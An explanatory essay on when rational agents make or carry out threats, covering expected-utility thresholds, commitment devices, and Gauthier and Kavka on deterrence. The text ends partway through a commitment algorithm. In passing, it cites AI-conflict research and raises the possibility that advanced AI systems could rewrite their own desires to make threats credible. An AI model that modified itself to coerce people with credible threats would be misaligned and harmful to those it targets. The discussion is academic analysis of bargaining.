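# When Rational Agents Refrain from Making or Carrying Out Threats

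## What a threat is and how to model one

A threat is an announcement by one agent, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target meets a demand. The demand can be to do something, hand something over, or refrain from acting, as when a state threatens war to deter an invasion. Bank robbers, ransomware gangs, and nuclear powers all make threats.

Much of the modern theory of threats goes back to two economists of the late 1950s, Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg. Both spent time at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, and they reached many of the same ideas independently. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed version of a lecture from March 1959, Ellsberg (1968) pointed out that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off and so seems irrational, a puzzle that has kept interest in the subject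 alive.

That oddity is nearly part of the definition. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes the threatened act as one that harms the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. In its example, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about a man's business unless he leaves the local market. If he stays and she runs the advertisements, she loses $100 and achieves nothing except harming his business.

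Threats differ from warnings and offers. A warning gives the hearer information about consequences that already hold, whereas a threat is an attempt to change them. In an example from Schiller's *Is that a threat?*, "If you take the last slice I'll punch you" is a threat, but the same news from a bystander is a warning. An offer is a proposal to make someone better off for complying, whereas a threat, as Kiener puts it in *Coercion*, is a proposal to make them worse off for not complying. "Better" and "worse" are usually measured from the default outcome, meaning what would have happened had nobody made a threat, though people can disagree about what that is.

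A rational agent might refrain from making a threat, or might make one and then not carry it out when the target refuses. The word "abstention" covers both, but they need separate explanations because one can occur without the other. A bluffer makes threats freely but never carries them out. A threatener with a fearsome enough reputation might be willing to carry out its threats but never need to, because every target gives in.

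In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Tobias Baumann, who writes about s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), asked what circumstances are "necessary and/or sufficient" to ensure that rational agents abstain from making threats or from carrying them out. A sufficient condition guarantees abstention by itself, while a necessary condition must hold for agents to abstain but may still leave many threats. Baumann also asked how likely the conditions are to hold in the most important scenarios. He asked this about the special case of agents who can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly, but the question is worth asking of any proposed condition, because a proof about perfect predictors has little practical value if no real agent comes close to being one.

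### The three-step game

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

In Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice first chooses whether to threaten Bob. If she does, Bob gives in or refuses. If he refuses, Alice carries out the threat or drops it. The letter *a* stands for the outcome in which the target gives in, *b* for the default outcome, and *c* for the outcome in which the threatener carries out the threat. Subscript 1 marks the threatener's payoff and subscript 2 the target's.

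| Outcome | Alice (threatener) | Bob (target) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: Bob gives in | a₁ = $11,000 | a₂ = $9,000 | $20,000 |
| *b*: no threat, or a refused threat that Alice drops | b₁ = $10,000 | b₂ = $10,000 | $20,000 |
| *c*: Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | c₁ = $9,500 | c₂ = $0 | $9,500 |

Alice likes *a* best, Bob likes *b* best, and both like *c* least. This pattern (a₁ > b₁ > c₁ for the threatener, b₂ > a₂ > c₂ for the target) makes the situation extortion, and the particular dollar amounts matter less.

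As the right-hand column shows, Bob's payment transfers $1,000 to Alice without destroying anything, but pressing the button destroys $10,500 and leaves both of them worse off than if Bob had paid. For this reason, an Effective Altruism Foundation research agenda on conflict among advanced AI systems classes carried-out threats as an inefficiency. It also counts the risk of retaliation or legal action among the threatener's costs. Alice's decision not to make a threat therefore lets Bob keep his $1,000, while a decision to drop the threat after he refuses prevents the $10,500 loss.

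The middle row covers two histories. Alice gets $10,000 if she stays silent, and the same if she threatens, hears "no" and walks away, so a failed bluff leaves her no worse off than staying silent. In real life it usually would. For example, a robber who hands a bank teller a note and then leaves empty-handed is worse off than one who stayed at home. The simplification is harmless for a first pass, but any argument that depends on it deserves some suspicion.

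Other models of threats share most of this structure. Ellsberg used a table that gives the victim two choices, resist or comply, and the threatener two, accept or punish, but leaves out the initial decision whether to threaten. The German economist Reinhard Selten included that decision in a 1976 model of kidnapping. In Selten's model, as *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes it, the kidnapper first chooses whether to go ahead with the plan, and the game ends if he does not. A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out if the target refuses. Selten had to assume that the threat to kill the hostage had some credibility, even though the kidnapper could not improve his own position by killing. Much of the disagreement about threats is over where credibility could come from.

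### When the target should give in

Suppose for the moment that Bob has some estimate of how credible Alice is. What should he do with it?

The standard answer uses expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a given agent. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In most of this literature, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Baumann assumes that utility rises linearly with money, so we can use dollars in place of utility here.

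Let *p* be the probability, in Bob's estimation, that Alice presses the button if he refuses. Refusing then has an expected utility of (1 − p) × b₂ + p × c₂, since he keeps everything if she backs down and loses everything if she does not. Giving in yields a₂ for certain. Bob should give in when

a₂ > (1 − p) × b₂ + p × c₂,

and rearranging for *p* gives

p > (b₂ − a₂) / (b₂ − c₂).

The top of the fraction is what giving in costs Bob, and the bottom is what he loses if Alice carries out the threat. For Bob, this is $1,000 / $10,000, or 10%. At that probability, refusing leaves him with an expected $9,000 (90% of $10,000), the same amount he would have after paying.

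In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, Casselman traces this threshold to Ellsberg's 1959 lectures, where Ellsberg called it the "critical risk". Casselman gives an example in which the victim suffers damage of 0 for refusing successfully, 20 for complying and 100 if punished. The critical risk is then 20/100, or one in five.

Alice only has to convince Bob that there is more than a 10% chance she will press the button. This threshold would fall to 0.1% if she asked for only $10 and rise to 90% if she asked for $9,000. Her own cost of $500 is not in the formula. It matters to Bob only as evidence about *p*, because a person who must pay to hurt him may be less likely to do it.

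Ellsberg's own example was a robbery in New York in December 1958, which Casselman retells. A "little old lady" passed a bank teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face, and that two men were in the bank with her. A glass of colourless liquid stood on the ledge, and about ninety customers were in the room. The teller handed over $3,420. He could not check the liquid, but the money was the bank's, so he probably had little to lose by complying, whereas acid would have injured him severely. Even a modest chance that the liquid was acid was therefore enough to make complying the better choice.

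Bob's 10% threshold assumes that losing everything he owns would be ten times as bad for him as losing a tenth of it. Most people would find it more than ten times as bad. If Bob finds it twenty times as bad, his threshold falls to 5%. A threatener can rarely observe how bad a target would find each loss, and the target's estimate of *p* is only a judgement. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art, because the payoffs and risks that decide it are subjective.

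The rule also assumes that giving in ends the matter. In the bank example, the robber takes the money and leaves, but Alice could take the $1,000 and press the button anyway. Bob therefore also needs assurance, meaning a reason to believe that the harm will not follow if he meets the demand. Suppose he sees a 10% chance that she presses the button after he has paid. Giving in is then worth 90% of $9,000, or $8,100, and his threshold rises from 10% to 19%.

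Alice or her friends could also come back next week with another demand. Baumann points out that giving in may cost much more than the sum demanded if it makes further threats more likely. If Bob expects one payment to lead to four more of the same size, giving in costs him $5,000 and the threshold is 50%. If he expects to lose the whole $10,000 through repeated payments, he has nothing to gain by paying, even when he is certain that Alice will press the button. The simple rule therefore fits one-off encounters between strangers better than it fits most of the threats that people worry about.

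### What counts as a solution

*p* is Bob's belief about Alice, but whether Alice threatens at all depends on what she expects from Bob. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* sets out the two assumptions they normally start from. The first is that the players are rational in the expected-utility sense above. The second is that their rationality and the structure of the game are common knowledge, which means that each player knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

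In this setting, a strategy is a complete plan that includes a choice for every point at which the player might have to act, even points the player does not expect to reach. Alice's strategy has to specify what she would do if Bob refused, even if she is sure that he will pay, and even if she never makes the threat.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. It is a weak test in one respect, because a strategy can include a foolish choice and still be a best response to the others, provided that play never reaches the point where the player would have to make that choice.

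*Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a monopolist who warns a would-be competitor that entering the market will start a price war. If the competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets 300. If it enters and the monopolist shares the market, the competitor gets 40 and the monopolist gets 50. If it enters and the monopolist fights, the competitor gets −10 and the monopolist gets 0. "Stay out" and "fight if they enter" form a Nash equilibrium, because the competitor would lose 10 by entering against a monopolist who fights, and the monopolist loses nothing by planning a fight that never happens. But if the competitor did enter, the monopolist would do better to share the market and get 50 than to fight and get 0.

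Selten proposed a stricter test, called subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame is, roughly, what remains of a game from some point onward. A set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if every player's choice is best at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The price-war equilibrium fails this test because "fight" is a bad choice in the subgame that begins after entry. The other Nash equilibrium, in which the competitor enters and the monopolist shares the market, passes. Selten shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics partly for this idea, and Mäler said in the *Award ceremony speech* that it excludes "empty threats".

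The stricter test applies to the game as written, with whatever choices the players really have at each point. If the monopolist could bind itself in advance to fight, its threat would be credible after all. Rasmusen recommends modelling this by adding an earlier move at which the monopolist commits itself, instead of going back to the looser standard. A commitment is an arrangement made in advance that removes a later choice or lowers its payoff. Baumann's three-step game contains no such move. Its last subgame begins after Bob has refused, when the only remaining choice is whether Alice presses the button.

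## The view that costly threats are empty without commitment

If Bob refuses in the three-step game, Alice's last choice is between pressing the button, which leaves her with $9,500, and walking away with $10,000. She walks away. Bob can work this out beforehand, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she expects to gain nothing by threatening him. This method of solving a game from the last move to the first is called backward induction. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda concludes more generally that, in one-off encounters, rational agents never carry out such threats, because the threats are not credible.

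The argument supports not carrying out a threat more firmly than it supports not making one. If the target refuses, Alice saves $500 by not following through. But a failed bluff does her no harm in this model, so she has a reason not to make the threat only if making it has some downside, such as a small risk of arrest.

The argument rests on these assumptions:

- Pressing the button costs Alice more than it brings her.
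- The two play once, and nothing Alice does to Bob affects her later dealings.
- The payoffs and the rationality of both players are common knowledge.
- Alice cannot commit herself in advance.
- The harm is all or nothing.

If Alice were allowed to commit, she could rig the button to fire automatically when Bob refuses, and he would pay. If she expected to deal with other targets later, it might be worth spending $500 to build a reputation for carrying out her threats.

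Common knowledge is probably the most fragile assumption, because a little doubt about the threatener's character is enough to make small demands profitable. Bob's threshold for paying was only 10%. If one in eight of the people who might threaten him would enjoy ruining him, and he cannot tell which ones, he should pay anyone who threatens him. That includes an Alice who would never press the button, so she now has a good reason to make the threat even though she still has no reason to carry it out. If only one in twenty were dangerous, Bob would refuse them all, but a demand for $10 would succeed even if the figure were one in five hundred.

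### When carrying out the threat pays

In *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002), the economists Steven Shavell and Kathryn Spier looked at what happens when harming the victim is profitable in itself. They assumed that the threatener cannot commit to doing harm if the victim refuses to pay, or to holding back if the victim pays, and can do the harm only once.

If the harm is costly to the threatener, the victim pays nothing, even when the game has no last round and the threatener is patient. *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, explains that to extract anything, the threatener would have to be ready to end the game at a loss whenever the victim withheld a payment, and at that point doing nothing is always better for the threatener.

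A photographer has a compromising picture of a man, and a newspaper would buy it for $900. Publication would cost the man $10,000. Nobody doubts that the photographer is willing to sell. But if the man pays him $5,000, the photographer can keep the money and sell the picture anyway, so the man doesn't pay and the newspaper publishes the picture.

Spreading the payments over a year does not help. In December, the last month, the photographer will sell whether or not the man pays, so the man will not pay. In November the photographer knows that no December payment is coming, so he sells then, and the man has no reason to make the November payment either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to January. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the photographer sells the picture at once and receives nothing from the man.

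With no last month, another equilibrium appears. Suppose each of them values a payment next month at 90% of the same payment today, and the man pays $100 a month. Once the photographer has this month's $100, the payments still to come are worth $90 + $81 + $72.90 and so on, which adds up to $900, the same as the newspaper's price. He may as well wait. The whole stream costs the man the equivalent of $1,000 today, far less than publication would. In general, let *p* now stand for the monthly payment, *b* for the threatener's gain from doing the harm, *v* for the victim's loss and δ (delta) for the discount factor, here 0.9. The arrangement can last if

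δp / (1 − δ) ≥ b and p / (1 − δ) ≤ v.

Any payment from $100 to $1,000 a month satisfies both conditions. Immediate publication with no payments is also still an equilibrium, so the two men cannot tell from rationality alone which equilibrium to expect. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, mention that some medieval cities similarly bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual contributions. A single large payment would have given the neighbour no reason to stay away the following year.

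Alice and the photographer fail for opposite reasons. Alice would lose $500 by pressing the button after Bob has paid, so he can be sure she won't press it then, but her threat isn't credible. The photographer's threat is credible, but his victim has no assurance that paying will prevent the harm. A threat needs both credibility and assurance to work, so the threatener must prefer to harm the target after a refusal and to hold back after a payment.

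The photographer also does not fit Oesterheld and colleagues' description of threats, which covers only harm that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. He would sell the picture anyway, so publication is the default outcome, and his victim pays for a better one. For threats in this narrower sense, the relevant result is the one about costly harm.

### Doing harm in small pieces

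That result depends on the harm being all or nothing. Schwarz and Sonin give the example of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who blackmailed Louis XV. D'Eon had secret letters about French preparations to invade Britain, and demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing the letters could have made d'Eon the most despised traitor on both sides of the Channel, so the court found the demands ridiculous. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the correspondence and vague hints that more existed. The king granted an allowance and let d'Eon stay.

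Schwarz and Sonin prove that a threatener who can do harm in small amounts, or run small risks of doing great harm, can extract payments even when the full harm would hurt both sides. Suppose Alice's button has only a 1% chance of working each time she presses it, and Bob pays her $50 a month. If he skips a month, she presses once. This costs her $5 on average and him about $100, so he does better to pay. She has a reason to press because, in this equilibrium, Bob would take an unpunished refusal as a sign that he need never pay again. She also has future income to protect, because the relationship will very probably survive a press, whereas pressing the original button ended it.

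The proof requires a game with no last round. If Alice can do harm only a fixed number of times, backward induction applies again and Bob pays nothing. Even without a last round, there is another equilibrium in which Bob never pays and Alice never presses. So when the harm is divisible, a threat can succeed even if inflicting the full harm would leave Alice much worse off, but success is not guaranteed.

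### Spite and the ultimatum game

Suppose Alice would enjoy seeing Bob ruined, and the satisfaction is worth $800 to her. If Bob refuses, pressing the button leaves her with the equivalent of $10,300 rather than $10,000, so her threat is credible without commitment. If the satisfaction is worth exactly $500, it offsets the cost of pressing, so she is indifferent and backward induction does not determine what she does. There is one equilibrium in which she would press and Bob pays, and another in which she would not press and he refuses.

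Spite can also ruin a threat. If Alice would enjoy Bob's downfall just as much after he had paid, she would take his $1,000 and press the button anyway, so he would have no reason to pay. For extortion to work, she needs a grudge that makes her want to hurt Bob only if he refuses. If Bob knows she has such a grudge, her threat is credible and he has assurance that she won't press the button if he pays. People can often see such feelings in one another, and the Effective Altruism Foundation agenda mentions signs of anger as a signalling mechanism that humans evolved and AI systems lack.

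Some of the best evidence that people will pay to punish comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. By backward induction, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. In practice, responders often reject unfair splits. Rejection rates vary with the setting, but a common rule of thumb is that responders reject offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time.

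The agenda treats such a rejection as equivalent to carrying out a threat in the one-shot game. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to cost the proposer $8. Alice would give up $500 to cost Bob $10,000, which is much less per dollar of harm. A target would therefore be unwise to assume that a human threatener will never act at a loss.

This evidence about people does not show that carrying out a costly threat is rational. Responders may care about fairness as well as money. In that case, rejecting a low offer can be the choice they prefer, and backward induction still works once their payoffs include fairness. They may also be applying habits from everyday life, where accepting bad treatment can lead to more of it. We cannot tell from the experiments alone which explanation is right.

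It is also unclear whether the evidence favours Alice. Responders reject offers they find unfair, and in the extortion game Bob is the one who can complain of unfairness. The feelings that lead people to reject $2 out of $10 could lead Bob to refuse Alice's demand even when paying would be cheaper. They could also make Alice less willing to punish him, unless she has persuaded herself that he owed her the money.

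### Can a rational agent intend to retaliate?

An agent with no grudge might still wish it could make a sincere threat. Philosophers studied such threats during the Cold War. Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage, so the nation must actually intend to strike back. But if the rival attacked anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might endanger humanity.

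One of Kavka's three paradoxical conclusions is that retaliating would be wrong, but intending to retaliate is right because the intention will very probably prevent a catastrophe without anyone firing. This contradicts the familiar principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thought the principle works in ordinary cases because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention directly affects the rival's behaviour.

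Kavka next concluded that a rational and morally good leader cannot form this intention. The leader can pledge to retaliate, but he knows that when the time came he would have conclusive reasons not to. A vengeful leader can form the intention, because he wants to punish the attacker however much this harms others. Kavka's third conclusion was that the good leader ought therefore to try to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education, until he becomes a person who would retaliate. He compared this future self to others to whom a defender might hand over the decision, such as a vengeful deputy or an automatic machine.

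All this depends on the inability to bluff. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, gives the example of a military commander who threatens the enemy with grossly disproportionate retaliation. Making such a threat can be permissible even when carrying it out would normally be wrong. This is much less puzzling, because a commander who can bluff need not intend to do anything wrong.

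Kavka's puzzle is about morality, but a version of it applies to Alice that concerns only her own interests. Suppose Bob can always tell whether she is sincere, and four out of five targets pay when a threat is sincere. Forming a real intention to press the button is then worth $700 to her on average (80% of $1,000, less 20% of $500). The question is whether she should press it if Bob turns out to be the one in five who refuses.

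In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to carry out a threat even at a loss. MacIntosh reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991). It is rational to form an intention when having it best serves one's aims, and nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. So if it was rational for Alice to intend to press, it must be rational for her to press, even though she loses by it.

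MacIntosh thought this looked like wishful thinking. Alice might benefit if pressing were rational, but that does not make it rational. We could equally start from the premise that pressing is irrational and conclude that she cannot rationally intend it. MacIntosh also reported an objection from the philosopher Mark Vorobej. Suppose we judge acts by the dispositions behind them. The most useful disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but after the attack it is to refrain, because there is no longer anything to deter. Gauthier replied that the agent had already allowed for failure when choosing the disposition. MacIntosh pointed out that deterrence could still succeed when the agent made that choice, but cannot after the attack.

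David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, accepted half of Gauthier's view. He held that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different actions, so the first can be right and the second wrong. It can therefore be rational to commit oneself to doing something irrational. Lewis saw nothing inconsistent in this, though he thought it sad that the right action might cause the wrong one.

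Lewis seems to have the stronger argument. The benefits of being an agent who would retaliate are a reason to become one, but they do not show that retaliating will achieve anything once deterrence has failed. His view still leaves the practical problem, which he discussed in a footnote, of how someone can implant an intention in himself. Muttering "I shall" is not enough. He would have to create a desire to retaliate, and then retaliating would at least satisfy that desire. Lewis replied that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would not fit with the person's other desires. If so, Alice needs some way to change herself before she can threaten sincerely. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour similarly held that Gauthier's reasoning makes sense only when a precommitment guarantees retaliation.

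### Gauthier changes his mind

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of carrying out failed threats, though he still rejected the view that a rational agent looks only at the future consequences of each act. One of his examples was Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before the time comes to drink, so Kavka thought that in the morning you would have no reason to drink it. Gauthier thought you should drink it, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, and only a person who would really drink the toxin can form the intention.

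His new test asks whether keeping to a commitment leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes, and so does helping a neighbour with his harvest after he helped with yours because you promised to return the help, even if you are about to move away and will never see him again. Carrying out Alice's threat fails the test, because she has $9,500 if she presses and would have had $10,000 if she had never threatened Bob. Gauthier concluded that it is normally irrational to carry out a threat that has failed to deter, and that a rational agent who knows this cannot sincerely make the threat. He admitted that this was somewhat embarrassing, as he had defended deterrence more than once.

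Gauthier treated threats and promises differently, even when both looked worthwhile in advance, because a refusal gives the threatener new information. Alice threatened Bob because she thought it was her best course of action, and once he refuses, she knows it was not. By contrast, when a neighbour helps with your harvest because of your promise, the promise has worked as you hoped.

Gauthier allowed an exception for policies. Suppose Alice threatens ten people, eight pay $1,000 each, and she presses the button on the two who refuse. She ends up $7,000 better off than she would have been with no policy of making threats, so by his test she may carry out those two threats. The exception does not cover what he called apocalyptic threats, where the loss from a single failure would exceed anything the policy could ever gain. Nuclear retaliation could easily be one of these.

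The exception is hard to defend. Alice would be $8,000 ahead if she took the eight payments and let the other two go. If pressing would make later targets more likely to pay, ordinary self-interest may already give her a reason to press, and she does not need Gauthier's theory. If it would not, Vorobej's objection applies to her policy just as it did to a single intention, because once she has received the payments, the best policy is to stop.

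Gauthier's main conclusion is stronger, and it gives rational agents a reason not to make one-off costly threats sincerely or carry them out. MacIntosh (2013) describes a drawback of this conclusion in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. People who badly want to prevent a massive harm may be unable to deter it because they hate harm too much to intend retaliation. Gauthier accepted that limit. He also suggested that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people, because the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resistance. Functional decision theory, a more recent account of rational choice, also judges an act by the policy or procedure that produces it.

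MacIntosh proposed instead that it is rational for Alice to adopt different aims if having them would better serve her present ones. On this view, she should come to care about punishing people who refuse her. Pressing the button would then be what she most wants to do, so it would be rational by the ordinary standard.

This works, but it changes the payoffs by giving Alice a grudge, so it does not show that the original Alice should press. It also requires rewriting one's own desires, which people can do only to a small degree. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda raises the possibility that advanced AI systems could modify themselves, which might make the proposal more practical for them.

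Both sides of this debate assume the threatener knows retaliation would be useless. Lewis doubted this about nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of the country had survived or how many weapons the enemy had left. A counterattack might be pointless, or it might disarm the enemy and save whoever remained. An intention to strike back only if it would do some good was therefore frightening enough, and involved no paradox. The same doubt applies to less terrible threats. Alice knows exactly what her button does and what she would lose by pressing it, but a real threatener may honestly believe that carrying out a threat would bring some advantage, and the target can seldom rule this out.

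## The view that threats pay for whoever can commit first

Alice can make her threat credible without changing her desires by rigging the button in advance. Suppose a timer will press it at noon unless Bob's $1,000 has arrived, and nobody can switch the timer off. Bob pays, so the button is never pressed, and Alice is $1,000 better off because she gave up the option of backing down.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his examples is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. The owner knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he won't go higher. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price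 of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet has made his claim true, and once he tells the owner about it, the owner can take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

A threat needs a slightly different commitment. The house buyer commits to what he will do, whereas Alice has to commit to how she will respond to what Bob does, or Bob would have no assurance.

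Schelling argued that a threat can be plausible even if it would hurt the threatener more than the target, which other game theorists had suggested was impossible. If a man threatens to blow his brains out all over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast, the threat's plausibility depends on whether you know that he has left himself no choice. Schelling also quotes an old history of India about bards who carried treasure through country where even a strong escort would not have been enough. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to kill himself, and would start by gashing his own limbs. Most robbers gave way because they feared being guilty of a bard's death.

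### What a commitment needs

A commitment works only if it is irrevocable, the target learns of it, and it comes before the target makes a commitment of its own.

The owner could try to get the house buyer's bet cancelled by offering the third person a small sum and pointing out that the bet will pay nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Alice's commitment could also be undone if her timer has a hidden switch. If noon approaches and Bob has not paid, she will want to switch the timer off, because doing so would save her $500 and him $10,000. If Bob knows about the switch, he has no reason to pay. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment behind it. He therefore thought a threatener should leave as little room as possible for judgement about when the threat applies.

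A timer that Bob never hears about just costs Alice $500. Kidnappers have the same problem if they cannot reach the victim's family, and Schelling suggested, perhaps not very seriously, a law that would lock up the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Being unreachable helps a target only before the threatener has committed. If Bob is out of town when the message about the timer arrives, he loses everything.

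The target can also commit first. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which gave pirates less reason to demand it. Some trucks carried signs saying the driver did not control the alarm and lock. A secret ballot protects voters because they cannot prove how they voted, so nobody can tell whether a threat changed their vote. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding, so the first person to make an offer wins. If people have to bargain by letter, though, both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, which prevents a sale.

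### How to make a threat believable

Ellsberg listed four techniques that a threatener can use:

- **Binding oneself irrevocably.** Alice's timer is an example.
- **Putting up a forfeit.** Alice could leave $600 with a lawyer, who will give it to charity if Bob refuses and she does not press the button. Walking away would then leave her with $9,400, while pressing would leave her with $9,500. Any forfeit above $500 is enough.
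- **Making the victim unsure of what would be rational.** Alice could hint that one of Bob's competitors will pay her for ruining him. Bob only has to think there is more than a 10% chance that she would press.
- **Appearing to be irrational, or actually being irrational.** Ellsberg's example of real irrationality was Hitler. Schelling's was a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself unless you give him $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

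A timer or a forfeit changes what Alice would do if Bob refused. Confusing Bob or acting mad may change only what he believes she would do, so a bluffer can use these tactics too, and Bob has reason to be more sceptical of them.

Commitments can also be expensive. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that a military threat has to convince the opponent that an attack is likely enough, and make fighting sufficiently worse for them than giving in. Mobilising an army can do both, but the expense may discourage a state from making threats, or persuade its leaders that it is easier to settle the matter by fighting. If Alice's timer cost more than $1,000 to build, she would have no reason to threaten Bob.

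### Threats that leave something to chance

Making a threat can be a mistake even when the commitment is perfect. Suppose pressing the button would cost Alice $5,000 rather than $500, and there is a 20% chance that Bob will fail to pay whatever she threatens, perhaps because he never sees her message. With the timer, she has an 80% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 20% chance of losing $5,000. On average she loses $200, so she should not make the threat.

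Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of harm. Alice could build a timer that has only a 12% chance of pressing the button if Bob doesn't pay. That is still above his 10% threshold, so he pays if he sees the message. Alice's expected loss from a failed threat is now 20% × 12% × $5,000, or $120. Her expected gain is still $800, so the threat is worth $680 to her.

More generally, let π be the risk she threatens, *P* the chance that the threat fails for reasons outside her control, *g* her gain if Bob pays and *k* the cost to her of pressing. The threat is effective and worth making if

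(b₂ − a₂) / (b₂ − c₂) < π < (1 − P)g / (Pk).

The left side is Bob's 10% threshold. The right side is 80% with these numbers, so any risk between 10% and 80% would work. Alice does best with a risk just above 10%.

In Schelling's more famous examples, the threatener does not fully control whether the harm happens. In one, a driver picks up a hitchhiker, who pulls out a gun. The driver accelerates to a dangerous speed and tells the hitchhiker to throw the gun out of the window. The speed makes a crash possible without the driver having to intend one. But they might crash before the hitchhiker has time to obey, so the driver has to choose a speed at which the risk is tolerable for a short while.

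Schelling thought that much of nuclear deterrence worked like this. Even if neither superpower would choose all-out war over a small territory, a crisis over it could lead to war through a false alarm, panic or a misunderstanding. He therefore saw limited war partly as a way to raise this shared risk until the other side backed down. A crisis can carry a real risk of nuclear war even if it ends without one, just as a round of Russian roulette is dangerous even if the player survives.

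Leaving the outcome to chance reduces the credibility problem but doesn't always remove it. If Alice has to start the 12% timer after Bob refuses, doing so costs her $600 on average and gains her nothing, so she still needs some commitment to start it. The problem disappears only when the confrontation itself creates the danger, without anyone having to choose it later.

### Which games does commitment change?

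Computer scientists have studied these ideas with smart contracts in mind. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. People can deposit money in it and specify in code what happens to the money depending on what others do. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, point out that nobody can change a smart contract after its owner deploys it, so the commitment is as strong as the network's security. On most blockchains anyone can read the contracts, so one contract can respond to the terms of another.

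In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) model a contract as a "cut" in the game tree, the diagram of all the ways a game could go. Before play begins, a player removes some of their own later options, leaving at least one at each point. Alice's timer, for instance, removes the option of walking away after a refusal. A player who commits early can make their cut depend on the cuts that others make later. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always use a contract that removes nothing.

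Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, use this model to ask when such commitments make no difference. They call a game Stackelberg *k*-resilient if giving any *k* players the power to commit, in any order, doesn't change the equilibrium payoffs. If this holds when every player can commit, the game is fully Stackelberg resilient. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied markets in which one firm commits to a strategy before its rival.

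Their simplest example is a game that is not resilient. Player 2 has a coin and can keep it or give it to player 1. Player 1 can then trigger nuclear annihilation, which is infinitely bad for both. Without annihilation, the payoffs are (0, 1) if player 2 keeps the coin and (1, 0) if player 2 gives it up, with player 1's payoff listed first. If player 1 cannot commit, player 2 keeps the coin because the threat of annihilation is empty. If player 1 can commit to automatic annihilation unless the coin arrives, player 2 hands it over, which changes the outcome from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

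Stackelberg resilience is probably the closest this literature comes to a necessary and sufficient condition. Nobody can use a commitment to change the payoffs in a resilient game, whereas in any other game some player can use one to improve their own payoff or worsen someone else's.

### Finding what the first committer can force

For games with two players who can see all earlier moves, there is a fairly simple algorithm, which Landis and Schwartzbach take from Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach. Both players can commit, and player 1 does so first. The algorithm starts at the ends of the game tree and works back to the beginning, keeping a list of the outcomes that player 1 can force:

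1. At an endpoint, the list contains only that outcome.
2. Where player 2 chooses between two branches, an outcome stays on the list only if player 2 prefers it to some listed outcome in the other branch. Player 1 can then threaten player 2 with the worse outcome.
3. Where player 1 chooses, all the listed outcomes from both branches stay. Player 1 can also add any other outcome further along that player 2 prefers to one already listed, because the worse outcome can serve as a threat to make player 2 commit to cooperating.
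4. At the start of the game, player 1 chooses their favourite outcome from the list.

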